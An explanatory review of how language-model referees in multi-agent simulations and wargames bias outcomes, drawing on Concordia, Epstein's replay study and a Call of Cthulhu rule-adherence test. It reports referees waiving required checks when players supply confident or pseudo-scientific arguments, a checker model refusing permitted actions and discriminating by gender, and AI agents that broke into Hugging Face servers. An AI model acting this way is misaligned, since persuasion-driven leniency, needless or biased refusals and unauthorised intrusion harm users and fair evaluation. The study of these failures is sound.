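# How the referee model biases outcomes in language model multi-agent simulations

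## What the referee model does in a simulation

A language model multi-agent simulation is a computer experiment in which several language models (the kind of program behind chatbots) play people, companies or states and interact over a series of turns. Researchers use these simulations to study social behaviour, compare AI systems and generate stories. The agents, or players, write what they are trying to do in ordinary language, so something has to decide what they achieve. In many simulations, another language model does this. Researchers call it a game master, adjudicator, umpire or narrator. Here, "referee" covers all of these, and a "ruling" is a referee's decision on one attempted action.

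Suppose Alice, a player in a simulated small town, writes that she is going out to buy cereal. The referee reads this and records that "Alice went to the grocery store and met Bob in the cereal aisle." The referee invented the meeting, and Bob did nothing this turn. It then tells Alice and Bob that they have met, tells a third player across town nothing, and deducts the price of the cereal from Alice's money. Next turn, all three players act on the information they have, and the meeting is part of the town's history.

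### The loop in Concordia

The example sentence about the cereal aisle comes from *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Concordia, a Google DeepMind software library for building such simulations. The paper describes the referee's job more explicitly than most. The referee, called the game master in Concordia, keeps a consistent state of the world, tells players what they can observe of it, decides what their actions do to the world and to each other, and resolves conflicts between actions, such as two players grabbing the last loaf.

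The cereal-aisle sentence is what Concordia calls an event statement, a line of plain English that establishes what happened as a result of an attempted action. For facts too important to the experiment to leave in prose, the researcher defines grounded variables, which are quantities the referee has to track and keep valid. The usual one is money, but a simulated election would track votes, and a simulated lobster fishery would track the remaining stock. If Alice tries to spend more money than she has, the referee can reply that the action is invalid.

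The referee also has a memory, a growing store of text to which it adds every event statement. The referee looks up entries that seem relevant instead of rereading everything, so an old event that the search misses has no influence on the next ruling, even if it should.

One turn then has four steps:

1. Action: a ~ p( · | P )
2. Event: e ~ p( · | G, a )
3. Update: G′ ~ p( · | G, M + e )
4. Observation: oᵢ ~ p( · | G′ )

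P is the text that describes the player's situation, character and plans. G is the text that describes the state of the world to the referee, and M is the referee's memory. The symbol p stands for the language model, and "~" means that the model draws a piece of text at random from everything it might write, with likelier texts coming up more often. The subscript i marks the player who receives the observation. (The paper's own equations also carry time steps, and functions that format P and G into prompts.)

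Most of the problems with referees are already visible in these four lines. The ruling in step 2 is a random draw, so the same action in the same world can succeed on one draw and fail on another. The ruling also depends on a, the text the player writes, so if a player includes reasons why the plan will work, the referee reads them too. G can contain things that no player knows, such as who is lying. Because e goes into the memory, a bad ruling in an early turn becomes an established fact in later turns.

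In step 4, if the referee judges that Bob did not notice an event, Bob gets no observation of it. One of the examples included with Concordia is an election in which one agent runs a smear campaign against a candidate for mayor. In a simulation like that, the referee decides who hears the smear, which may matter as much as anything the candidates do.

### What the 2025 redesign changed

*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a rebuilt version of Concordia in which players and the game master are the same kind of object, an "entity", which is little more than a name and a set of components. A component is a reusable module, such as a memory, a plan or a record of who owns what, and it can combine Python code with calls to a language model. The game master's behavior therefore depends on the components the user chooses.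 The user can let it produce "whatever its LLM comes up with", constrain it tightly with hard-coded limits, or choose something in between.

The user also chooses when players act. Players can all act at once, as traders do when they submit orders to a market. They can also take turns, in an order that the game master may decide, or act whenever they like, as on social media.

The redesign separates the engineer who writes components from the designer who assembles them, and it gives the designer ready-made sets of components, called "prefabs", to start from. This is convenient, but it also means a social scientist can run a study without considering how much freedom the referee has to make rulings, because someone else has already decided that.

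How much freedom the referee should have depends on what the simulation is for. Vezhnevets and colleagues adapt a classification from Ron Edwards, who wrote about why people play tabletop role-playing games, to describe three kinds of user. An Evaluationist wants to find out which AI system performs better, and needs a fair and repeatable contest. A Dramatist wants a good story. A Simulationist wants a model of real social or physical processes, in Edwards's phrase "a little pocket universe without fudging". These aims conflict. A referee that lets a desperate plan succeed because it makes a better scene helps the Dramatist but ruins the Simulationist's experiment. The library lets users configure the referee for their purpose, but the setting is only an instruction to a model, and a researcher would have to test whether a referee instructed to serve a Simulationist really stops ruling like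 a storyteller.

### Code, judgement and mixtures of the two

A simulation does not need a referee model. In a rules engine, program code computes every outcome from fixed rules. If Alice has six coins and the cereal costs ten, the purchase fails, as it would for any player. At the other extreme, a referee model decides outcomes freely, and might write that the shopkeeper knows Alice and lets her pay the rest tomorrow. In a mixed design, the code blocks the payment and the model writes the conversation at the till.

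The free ruling isn't obviously the worst of these, since shopkeepers do extend credit and a simulated shop without it is less realistic. The bigger advantage of a model is that it can rule on actions nobody foresaw and no table of rules covers, such as "I hint to the mayor's brother that the audit has found something". *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues) places this kind of play at the open-ended end of war gaming, where players describe their moves in natural language and adjudicators propose outcomes. The drawback is that a free referee's rules exist only as tendencies in a model, so a reader can't inspect them and object to a particular line, as they could with the code of a rules engine.

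*Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (Dizaji, 2024) runs similar economies in Concordia and in the AI-Economist, a coded world whose agents learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. In the AI-Economist, agents built the most relative to trading when they voted and the government carried out the vote. In Concordia, the system under which agents built the most seemed to depend on the game master. Agents built more houses under a fully utilitarian system when the game master focused on equality, and under a fully libertarian system when it focused on productivity.

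This evidence is only suggestive, and Dizaji calls the work exploratory. The two worlds had different kinds of players as well as different ways of settling outcomes, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the referee. The contrast within Concordia is more relevant, but the game master there also resembled a central planner, so changing its aims may have changed economic policy as well as the rulings.

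### Referees and judges

Language models also grade work, which looks much like refereeing. A judge model reads a finished piece of work, such as an essay, a chat or the transcript of a whole simulation, and scores it. The two tasks can be nearly identical for the model, since in both it reads a text containing claims about its own merits and decides whether the attempt succeeded.

If a judge scores a transcript badly, another judge can score the same transcript later, but a referee's ruling changes the world while the simulation is running. If the referee had ruled that Alice missed Bob, Bob would have done something else next turn, and we have no record of what he would have done. Swapping referees halfway produces a different history, and by turn five nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the new referee's rulings and how much from players responding to a changed world.

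Researchers have studied judges far more than referees. In *Thumb on the scale*, which reports an experiment comparing ways of refereeing, Epstein (2026) argues that the two roles have the same structure and that lessons about referees should carry over to judges. Epstein concedes that this transfer is so far "an argument and not a result". The same caution applies to assuming that referees share a bias found in judges.

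### Where the role comes from

Concordia's game master comes from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons, in which one participant describes the world and plays every character the other participants do not. Rules, dice and paper records constrain the story, so a character whose health falls to zero dies even if the player argues well against it.

War games have had umpires for much longer. In the 1820s a Prussian officer, Georg von Reisswitz, developed Kriegsspiel, a training game for officers in which players wrote orders for troops on a map and an umpire worked out the results. The early umpires used tables and dice, so a given cannon firing on a given line of infantry did damage within a known range. Prussia then won wars in 1866 and 1870, and other powers gave war gaming some of the credit. Hanley (2017), in *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm*, notes that as war gaming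 spread after those victories, methods that relied on the game director's judgement became more popular. According to Epstein, many umpires had found the rules too slow for real operations. Relying on judgement introduced its own biases, and both methods have been used ever since.

War gamers today distinguish three kinds of adjudication, which Epstein defines using the US Naval War College's handbook. In rigid adjudication, "predetermined rules, data, and procedures" determine the results. In free adjudication, the adjudicators determine them using their "professional judgment and experience". In semi-rigid adjudication, the rules produce a result, which the lead adjudicator may modify or overrule.

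Semi-rigid adjudication falls between a rigid rules engine and an unconstrained referee model. The rules produce an answer, and the referee model can change it. This is a little different from the shop example, where code handles the money, the model handles the conversation, and neither changes the other's output.

Umpires have always controlled information too. The *War Gamers' Handbook* describes games in which each side knows only what it realistically would, and only the umpires know certain facts, such as the weather or how other countries will react. Players send their moves to a control cell, where the adjudicators sit, which then gives them their next problem.

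### The adjudicator as a dominant player

Anyone who referees a game has a great deal of power over it. Downes-Martin (2013) argues in *Adjudication* that war gamers are wrong to treat adjudicators as "impartial controllers instead of dominant players".

For ordinary battles, adjudicators can base the rules on physics and a long record of small-unit actions, and roll dice within a known range of results. But Downes-Martin argues that the games most worth playing concern situations without such a record, such as information warfare during a regional nuclear conflict. With no rules to apply, the adjudicators have to decide what could happen, which of those things did happen, and what to tell each side. They usually know no more about the subject than the players, and if their expert advisers do know more, he asks why those experts are not playing. The adjudicators therefore make up the rules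 as they go, based on their own beliefs about how the world works.

To remedy this, he proposes studying the adjudicators in the same way as the players, by recording what they did, what they believed and what effect they wanted each ruling to have. He gives particular weight to possibilities that people dismiss. In Japanese war games before the battle of Midway, the participants discounted the possibility that American carriers would appear on the fleet's flank, where they then appeared. The useful finding in that game was the belief that led senior officers to dismiss this possibility.

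Downes-Martin supports these claims with general psychology on overconfidence and on how beliefs survive contrary evidence, not with measurements of adjudicators. He offers a 2009 deterrence game as a partial example, but it collected the players' beliefs and not the adjudicators', so it doesn't test his remedy. His core argument, however, is about control and hardly depends on psychology. Whoever decides what happened and who learns of it shapes the game more than any single player can, whether the adjudicator is a person or a language model.

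The referee may bias outcomes more in a simulation than in a human wargame, because a human control cell contains several people who can argue, while a simulation often has one model making thousands of rulings with the same habits. But model referees are also unusually easy to study, because a researcher can give a model the same action again with no memory of its first ruling, which is impossible with a human referee. The practices recommended in the 2023 Concordia paper include testing predictions on new data, checking how faithfully a model represents human groups and varying the wording of prompts, but none of them singles out the game master, Concordia's term for the referee.

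### Three kinds of fault

"Bias" is too loose a word for what such a study might find. A hypothetical experiment tests whether talking before acting helps players, using 100 attempts with talk and 100 without. In truth, talk makes no difference, and half of the attempts in each group should succeed.

A referee may be inconsistent, passing some attempts that should fail and failing some that should pass, with no pattern. The totals still come out at around 50 and 50, with extra scatter that averages out over more runs of the experiment. But any conclusion that depends on one particular attempt is less reliable.

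Or the referee may have a constant tilt. Say it is lenient and lets through ten attempts in every hundred that should have failed, in both conditions. Now the totals are 60 and 60. The comparison survives, because talk still appears to make no difference, but anyone who quotes 60 per cent as a forecast is wrong. (Even this tilt cannot stay constant everywhere, since an action with a 95 per cent chance of success has no room for ten points more.)

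Referee bias is damaging when it differs between the conditions being compared. For example, players who have talked may write more polished proposals, and the referee may be lenient only towards polished proposals. If the totals are 60 with talking and 50 without, the researcher reports that talking helps, even though the referee's leniency produced the difference. More runs make this false result look more certain.

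The total number of successes is a poor guide to which fault a referee has. Epstein replayed the same actions with the same dice rolls and found that changing the refereeing method could change which actions succeeded while leaving the number of successes almost unchanged. A researcher who checks only the overall success rate might catch a constant tilt but would probably miss the other two faults.

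## How much the rules leave to the referee's judgement

Epstein replayed nine finished games to measure the effect of giving a referee more or less freedom. Each action kept its original die roll, so the dice can't explain why an action succeeds under one ruling and fails under another. Epstein calls this difference a changed outcome, and found no earlier study that compared refereeing methods while holding everything else fixed.

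### The exercise and the replay

The games come from an exercise about an incident in July 2026, in which AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Seven roles, including the lab, the investigators, a regulator and rival labs, dispute what the evidence proves about the agents' intentions. Each game has six turns, each representing a month. Epstein used three standards of proof, with three sets of dice rolls for each. This gives nine games of 42 actions, 378 in total.

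A fixed script supplies all the actions, so the players never react to a ruling. Any difference between two sets of rulings has to come from the referee, which makes the setup a good test of referees, though a poor imitation of a live simulation. Epstein therefore measures only changes to single rulings, not how much a whole game would change once players responded to them.

Each action comes with the player's own estimate of its chance of success, a list of pros and cons, and the effects it will have if it succeeds. The referee turns these into a difficulty and a modifier, and a 20-sided die does the rest. The action succeeds if the roll plus the modifier is at least as high as the difficulty. In the rigid version, a formula sets the difficulty:

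difficulty = round((100 − stated per cent) / 5) + 1

The result must be between 1 and 20. The modifier is the number of pros minus the number of cons, capped at 3 in either direction, plus an adjustment for the player's resources.

Epstein's example is an action that the player gives a 60 per cent chance. The formula sets the difficulty at 40/5 + 1 = 9. Since 12 of the die's 20 faces show 9 or more, the action would succeed 60 per cent of the time without a modifier. This action has a modifier of +2, so a roll of 10 gives a total of 12 and the action succeeds. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ruled freely on the same action and roll, it set the difficulty at 12 with no modifier, so the total was 10 and the action failed.

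A free referee like this one gets no starting number and treats the player's stated odds as one more claim to assess. A semi-rigid referee gets the rulebook's numbers and may adjust them if the arguments justify it, as long as it records why. Both read the scenario, the standard of proof, the action, the player's resources and their own earlier rulings in that game.

Epstein gave both jobs to Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 5, and also tried a panel of four models. Researchers call a model through software known as a harness. Opus ran in two harnesses, a bare request containing only the referee's prompt and an agent session, which adds its own instructions and tools. Gemini ran only on bare requests.

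### Fixed rules can be generous

The rulebook isn't neutral, even though it involves no judgement by any model. It gives the players an average chance of 0.743, while their own estimates average 0.585. The whole increase comes from the modifier, because the average difficulty of 9.29 would by itself give a chance of about 0.585. Each point of modifier adds one winning face to the die, or 5 percentage points, so an increase of 16 percentage points means that the average modifier was about +3.

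The scripted players tended to list more pros than cons or to have supporting resources, and the formula added to the odds they had already claimed. A sensible player would presumably have considered those advantages before writing "60 per cent", so the rules may well count them twice. Traditional rigid adjudication avoids this problem because its tables are based on data that doesn't depend on what the player claims. Epstein concedes that "rigid" is a stretch as a name for this formula.

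This doesn't show that 0.743 is too high, since the scripted players may have been too modest. But it does mean that a referee's agreement with the rulebook is not evidence that the referee is strict. Generosity in the formula is easier to find than generosity in a model, because anyone who has the formula can check it with a few lines of arithmetic.

### The same referee, run twice

To measure how much a referee's rulings vary by chance, Epstein had each model rule again on the same actions with the same rolls. The noise floor is the share of outcomes that changed.

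The noise floor was 2.9 per cent for Opus and 6.1 per cent for Gemini under semi-rigid adjudication, and 15.9 and 13.5 per cent under free adjudication. Neither model was steadier under free adjudication in any of the nine games. Epstein expected this direction before seeing any data, since a referee that starts from a given number will vary less than one that starts from nothing. The size of the difference is more interesting, because about one action in seven succeeded or failed depending on which run of the free referee the researcher used.

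If a referee moves the required roll on a twenty-sided die by one, the outcome changes one time in twenty. To change 15.9 per cent of outcomes, two readings of the same action must set required rolls that differ by about three on average, or about 16 percentage points in the chance of success. Some of this difference may build up over a game, because the referee in each run reads its own earlier rulings, so an early difference can influence later ones.

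Two referees with exactly the same tendencies would still disagree about as often as each disagrees with itself, so disagreement between models should be compared with the average of their noise floors. When Epstein replaced Opus with Gemini under free adjudication, 17.5 per cent of outcomes changed. The average noise floor was 14.7 per cent, which leaves 2.8 points to attribute to the change of model. Under semi-rigid adjudication, the swap changed 7.7 per cent of outcomes against an average floor of 4.4 per cent, which leaves 3.3 points. Nine games are too few to be sure that either difference is real.

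The same correction applies to departures from the rulebook. The free referees changed 12.4 per cent (Opus) and 11.6 per cent (Gemini) of the rulebook's outcomes. The rulebook always gives the same outcome, so only the referee adds noise, and Epstein subtracts half of the referee's noise floor rather than all of it. This leaves 4.5 percentage points for Opus and 4.9 for Gemini. So about one outcome in twenty reflects a consistent disagreement between the free referee and the rules, and a little over half of the changes are due to chance.

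For semi-rigid referees, the remainders are 3.6 points for Opus and 1.7 for Gemini, and Gemini's is too small to distinguish from zero.

### Two uses of the same permission

Both semi-rigid referees were allowed to adjust the rulebook's difficulty number where the argument warranted it. Gemini kept the rulebook's number in 92.9 per cent of rulings and Opus in 16.4 per cent.

Gemini changed 18 of the rulebook's outcomes and Opus changed 19 or 20, depending on the harness, even though Opus overrode the rules more often. Opus was also more consistent on a second run. Its many adjustments were small and probably mostly cancelled out. Its average difficulty was 9.13 in one harness and 9.42 in the other, close to the rulebook's 9.29, and changing the difficulty by one rarely changes the result of a roll on a 20-sided die. How often a referee overrides the rules is therefore a bad measure of how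 much it changes the game.

Epstein also measured how closely the difficulty followed the player's stated odds. The rulebook has a correlation of −1 by construction, which means that the difficulty falls in exact step as the player claims better odds. Semi-rigid Gemini came close at −0.93, while semi-rigid Opus was at −0.60 on bare requests and −0.65 in the agent session. Under free adjudication the correlation was much weaker, at −0.31 for Gemini and −0.14 or −0.41 for Opus.

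It isn't clear whether a researcher should want a referee that closely follows the player's estimate of its chances or one that ignores it. The first will reward players who overstate their chances, while the second has to base its ruling mainly on the player's argument.

More freedom made Gemini a harsher referee and Opus a more generous one. Gemini's average chance of success fell from 0.753 when semi-rigid to 0.672 when free, while Opus's rose from 0.714 to 0.770 on bare requests. Epstein also broke down the variation in the referees' odds. The method alone accounted for 0.2 per cent of it and the model alone for 1.0 per cent, but the combination of method and model accounted for 5.6 per cent. The action itself explained 34 per cent. No factor in the experiment explained the remaining 59 per cent, part of which is the noise measured in the repeat runs.

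### Why the pass rate hides the changes

Epstein's totals show how a nearly unchanged number of successes can hide these differences. (The last two columns follow from the totals by arithmetic.)

| Referee | Successes out of 378 | Outcomes changed from the rulebook | Failures turned into successes | Successes turned into failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook alone | 271 | – | – | – |
| Semi-rigid, Gemini | 279 | 18 | 13 | 5 |
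| Semi-rigid, Opus, agent session | 258 | 19 | 3 | 16 |
| Semi-rigid, Opus, bare request | 265 | 20 | 7 | 13 |
| Free, Gemini | 251 | 44 | 12 | 32 |
| Free, Opus, agent session | 280 | 47 | 28 | 19 |
| Free, Opus, bare request | 287 | 38 | 27 | 11 |

Free Opus changed 47 outcomes in the agent session, raising 28 and lowering 19, so successes rose by only 9 and the pass rate moved from 72 to 74 per cent. The referees disagreed about one action in eight, but the pass rates alone would make them look interchangeable.

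Free Gemini turned 32 successes into failures and only 12 failures into successes, and its pass rate of 66 per cent would at least make a careful researcher suspicious. But the pass rate doesn't show which actions had their results changed, and in a game with seven roles and conflicting aims, that determines who gets what they wanted. The changes also affected some of the exercise's published findings.

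### What the replay can't settle

The exercise has no correct answers, and no human umpires have ruled on the same 378 actions, so Epstein can show that a referee changed a ruling but not whether the ruling got better or worse. The low noise of the semi-rigid referees makes experiments easier to repeat, but it doesn't show that their rulings are accurate. The bare formula has no noise at all, since it gives the same ruling every time, yet it may be counting the players' advantages twice.

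The evidence is also narrow. It comes from one scenario and two models, and much of the scripted text recurs across the nine games, so the 378 actions carry less information than 378 unrelated ones would. The repeat runs took place six weeks after the originals. The providers could have updated the models in between, and the noise floor would include the effect of any update. Human umpires in free games usually know the whole state of the game, but these referees saw only part of it and might have ruled more consistently with more context.

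Epstein founded the Long Game Project, the consultancy that built the exercise and its engine, and discloses that the consultancy could profit from wider use of these refereeing methods. The rulings and scripts are available on request, but the engine is not. Someone else should repeat the exercise with another scenario, ideally with human umpires alongside.

### Models and harnesses

The 3 points that Epstein attributes to the choice of model probably don't generalise, because the figure comes from only two models and depends heavily on which two. In *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models the same referee's prompt in a test with agreed right answers, and found error rates from 2.47 to 18.17 per cent. The version of Qwen3 that reasons at length before answering did worse than the ordinary one. In *CriticaLLM*,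 Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues (2026) found that the share of forbidden actions a referee let through varied a good deal among four models. Both tests used players who argued for their actions, so the differences may reflect how well the models resist persuasion more than how well they referee in general.

Judge models also differ more from one another than Epstein's referees did. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judge models agreed with their own earlier verdicts 86 per cent of the time and with each other 76 per cent of the time, a gap of 10 points. That study used a different task and a different measure from Epstein's.

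Epstein's evidence that the harness affects outcomes is weaker. Moving Opus from the agent session to bare requests changed 5.0 per cent of outcomes under semi-rigid adjudication and 14.6 per cent under free adjudication. The second figure is slightly below the 15.9 per cent that changed when Epstein reran Opus in the agent session, so it is not evidence of a harness effect. The 5.0 per cent might reflect a harness effect, but Epstein didn't repeat the bare-request runs, so we don't know how much their outcomes vary from run to run.

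The harness changed the difficulties and modifiers that Opus set, but the players' chances stayed nearly the same. As a free referee in the agent session, Opus set an average difficulty of 11.68 and an average modifier of 7.24. On bare requests, it set 7.42 and 2.72. Subtracting the modifier from the difficulty gives an average roll needed of about 4.4 in the agent session and 4.7 on bare requests. Comparing difficulty alone would make the referee in the agent session look much harsher than it was.

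### Instructions

Many free referees get less guidance than Epstein's. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, describe Snow Globe, an open-source system in which the referee's main instruction is to "weave these plans into a cohesive narrative". The referee has to write a story and is left to decide whose plan works. Real political crises also involve important events that no leader ordered, such as riots or terrorist attacks. Hogan and Brennen found that they could get the referee to add such events by including the sentence "Include unexpected consequences."

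They don't measure how the sentence affected the players' success. It seems likely to matter, because unexpected consequences often make plans fail, so a researcher who adds the sentence to make a game more realistic may also make it harder. Dizaji's Concordia results, which shifted with the game master's aims, are consistent with such an effect.

Sometimes the referee gets no criteria. *Back to the Basics in Wargaming* (Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield, 2025) describes a US Army War College game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Staff asked a language model to compare two student teams' plans and recommend an outcome, and deliberately let it choose its own standards. It compared the plans on risk versus decisiveness, how well they combined different kinds of forces, and their use of alliances.

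The staff noticed that these standards roughly matched their curriculum, but they had already loaded their course material into the model and told it to give that material priority. A free referee still takes its standards from somewhere, and here the uploaded reading seems to have served as a rulebook. The model's choice of standards had a limited effect on this game because the staff reviewed its output and decided the results of large battles themselves, a check that a simulation without staff would lack.

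Tighter instructions seem to help referees follow rules. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes a three-stage wargame experiment. When AI ran the whole game, it told a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. In the first game with humans, it was good at explaining the rules but worse at carrying them out. In the second, the organisers gave it the rules in a structured format, and its compliance and the clarity of its rulings improved significantly. The centre gives no figures, and the people involved had already practised in the first game, so the format may not explain all of the improvement.

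### Temperature

Epstein used each provider's default temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, and did not record the value. Some of the noise floor may therefore come from the temperature, which a researcher could lower. Several published tests have examined this in graders, but none have in referees.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95 per cent of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70 per cent at temperature 1. If temperature affects referees in the same way, the difference between Epstein's free and semi-rigid referees might be much smaller at a low temperature.

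A judge's consistency depends on the question it is asked as well as the setting. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable judge on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3 per cent of cases. Two runs picked at random would therefore differ in at least a quarter of cases, since at least two of the three possible pairs disagree whenever the runs are not unanimous. On a test that used summaries, two models rated coherence consistently but fluency very inconsistently. A referee's noise floor may likewise differ between, say, battles and negotiations, so a researcher could not assume that a measurement from one applies to the other.

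Setting the temperature to zero would make a lenient referee more repeatable but no stricter, if referees behave like the essay graders in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026). The paper tested 11 models as graders at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. The higher setting accounted for 38 to 100 per cent of the variation between repeat runs, depending on the model, but each grader's average severity changed by at most 9 points on a scale of 1,000.

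## Leniency towards well-argued actions

A player usually describes an action and argues for it in the same message. The referee should take some of that argument into account, such as a climber's mention of a rope, because a rope makes reaching the top more likely. But the odds shouldn't depend on how confidently the climber writes. A referee that rewards confident writing shows differential leniency, meaning it is more lenient towards some players or kinds of action than others.

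### Why a referee might take the player's word

A language model first learns to predict how a text continues. When the narrator of a novel writes that a scout leapt across a gap, the leap has happened, and the story continues from the other side. A player who writes "I leap across and land on the balcony" uses the same kind of sentence for something that hasn't happened yet, so the most natural continuation is a story in which the player has landed on the balcony.

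Developers then train the model further on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. This is a likely source of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with users even when they are wrong or break the rules. Chen and colleagues, who ran the Call of Cthulhu test, suspected that the two habits together would lead a referee to build on a player's words like a writing prompt instead of checking them against the state of the game.

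*You Have Thirteen Hours in Which to Solve the Labyrinth* (2024), which tested a model as game master, contains a small example. A player, Jake, announced that another player's persuasion roll had a difficulty of 3. Setting the difficulty is the game master's job, but the model repeated Jake's number and told the other player to roll against it. In the same reply, it told off a third player for speaking for the game master's characters, so it was enforcing some of the rules.

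A model might also accept a false statement because it doesn't know it is false. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) separated the two explanations by taking false premises that models had let pass in conversation and asking the models directly whether they were true. The models correctly called 51 to 75 per cent of them false, so in at least those cases they had the knowledge and didn't use it. The study didn't test referees, but a referee that knows wet tiles are slippery could also fail to use that knowledge when judging an action.

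### One jump, worded four ways

Each case in Chen and colleagues' test pairs a "scenario truth", which the referee must treat as objective reality, with a text written by the player. In one scenario, set in ancient China, heavy rain has made a roof slick, and the player wants to jump across a wide gap over a rocky courtyard to a teahouse balcony.

In the neutral version, the player takes a run and tries to jump the gap. In the version that claims expertise, the player is an imperial scout, used to rooftop chases, who can clear the gap easily. Another version gives an irrelevant reason that sounds scientific: the rain creates surface tension on the tiles, so a player who plants both feet at 45 degrees can use "hydraulic friction" to jump twice as far. The last version leaves out the risk and has the player "successfully" leap across.

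The roof is equally wet in all four, so the correct ruling each time is that the player has to roll the dice. Even the scout's experience is no reason to skip the roll, because in Call of Cthulhu a character's experience is already part of the skill score that the player rolls against.

### The Call of Cthulhu study

Three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) wrote the test cases. Each model wrote six risky situations for every combination of 16 skills and four settings, and worded each situation four ways, for 1,536 cases. Each also wrote 256 cases about routine actions that need no roll. In total there are 5,376 cases, of which 4,608 require a roll and 768 don't.

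An experienced Keeper (the game's term for a referee) and a long-time player reviewed the samples and corrected some of them. A second Keeper independently reviewed them all, and a third checked a random tenth. The 22 models then received the scenario truth and the same instructions, which told them to rely strictly on that truth and to call for a roll if and only if it implied meaningful risk or difficulty.

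On average, the models waived 9.26 per cent of the rolls they should have required, which the study calls a false pass. They demanded an unnecessary roll, or false check, in only 0.08 per cent of the routine cases. The wording made a large difference to the false passes:

| Player's wording | Required rolls waived, average of 22 models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.63% | 0.09% | 12.41% |
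| Claims expertise | 9.58% | 0.87% | 25.61% |
| Plausible but irrelevant reason | 17.05% | 3.04% | 43.14% |
| Leaves out the risk | 6.78% | 1.39% | 16.23% |

Each situation appears in all four wordings, so the difficulty of the situations can't explain the differences between the rows. The wording with an irrelevant reason was the most effective against 17 of the 22 models.

A bad reason worked about two and a half times as well as wording that left out the risk, which counts against the idea that referees simply continue the player's story. If they did, leaving out the risk should work best, because that wording often narrates the success. One possible explanation is that the instructions also asked the model to justify its ruling in up to 30 words, and a player who gives a reason has already drafted that justification. The study doesn't test this explanation.

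Even when models rightly required a roll, they named the wrong skill 5.64 per cent of the time. This can also change the outcome, since a character may be good at climbing but bad at jumping.

### Differences between models

DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest failure rate of the 22 models and GPT-5.4 the highest, counting both kinds of error. GPT-5.4 waived 8.33 per cent of required rolls under neutral wording and 43.14 per cent when the player gave an irrelevant reason. Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, waived slightly fewer rolls for players who claimed expertise than for players who wrote neutrally.

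Newer models did not always fail less often. The failure rate for OpenAI's models rose from 14.34 per cent with GPT-5 to 18.17 with GPT-5.4, then fell to 7.18 with GPT-5.5. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet rose from 3.39 per cent with version 4.5 to 4.80 with version 4.6, then fell to 3.11 with version 5. The newest of the 22 models dates from June 2026.

Reasoning at length before answering didn't help overall either, but the breakdown for Qwen3-235B is more interesting than its totals of 10.88 per cent with reasoning and 8.58 without. Under neutral wording, the reasoning version waived 5.56 per cent of required rolls, and the ordinary one almost none (0.09 per cent). Given an irrelevant reason, they waived 19.53 and 21.70 per cent. The bad argument therefore added about 14 percentage points for the reasoning version and nearly 22 for the ordinary one. A researcher comparing players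 who argue with players who don't might do better with the reasoning version, even though it makes more mistakes. (The other reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, was the worst in its family, but also the oldest.)

Other studies do find that stronger models are harder to sway. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* tested 17 models and reports that larger models and reasoning models resisted sycophancy better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested whether adding harmless filler to an answer would sway a judge, and found a bias of 0.547 for a very small model and roughly 0.13 for much stronger ones. Improvement may be easier to see between a tiny model and a capable one than among the commercial models that Chen and colleagues mostly compared.

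Chen and colleagues found no sign that referees favour arguments written in their own style, after allowing for how persuasive each writer was and how robust each referee was. This matters because many simulations use one model for both the players and the referee.

### Does the leniency run only one way?

Chen and colleagues conclude that models are "systematically biased toward leniency". The gap between 9.26 and 0.08 per cent is not decisive evidence of this, because the two halves of the test weren't equally hard.

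The instructions for the routine cases specified actions that any ordinary person would perform without hesitation, with no obstacle, adversary or hazard. Only an extremely strict referee would demand a roll for these, and the 22 models together did so about 14 times in nearly 17,000 rulings. A fairer test would include actions that sound dangerous but aren't, such as crossing a sturdy bridge over a deep gorge. Without such cases, the study can show that referees waive rolls they should require, but not that they rarely require unnecessary ones.

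The 9.26 per cent average also depends on which model wrote the scenarios. Models waived 17.00 per cent of the rolls in cases written by Gemini and 2.11 per cent in cases written by GPT-5.4. Part of this gap exists without persuasion, since the figures under neutral wording were 6.71 and 0.34 per cent. Some of Gemini's situations may have been less clear about the need for a roll, despite the human checks. The comparison between wordings is more reliable than the average because it holds the situation fixed.

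Another problem is that the study counts every waived roll as an unearned success, when some may have been automatic failures. The instructions told referees to let routine actions succeed and impossible ones fail without a roll. A referee might read the claim about hydraulic friction, decide that nobody can jump that far, and rule that the player falls. The study would record this as a false pass. The models' short written reasons could show how often this happened, but the published figures don't separate automatic successes from automatic failures.

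If every waived roll counted as a success and the actions would otherwise have had an even chance, waiving 9.26 per cent of the rolls would raise the average success rate by only about 4.6 percentage points. Many referees roll for everything and use their judgement to set the odds instead. In Epstein's replay, some free referees set higher average odds than the rulebook and others set lower ones, so they showed no general drift towards generosity. This doesn't contradict the Call of Cthulhu result, because Epstein didn't vary the wording, and a referee that favours well-argued actions and is hard on the rest could produce the same average.

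Referees can be too strict. Berlaimont and colleagues had a model check whether each action was allowed before their game master acted on it. The model blocked a player from shooting an arrow at a ghost because ghosts aren't physical. Its leniency also varied with no argument involved. It stopped a female character from exploring the dungeon alone, on the grounds that she was a girl, but allowed a male character to do so.

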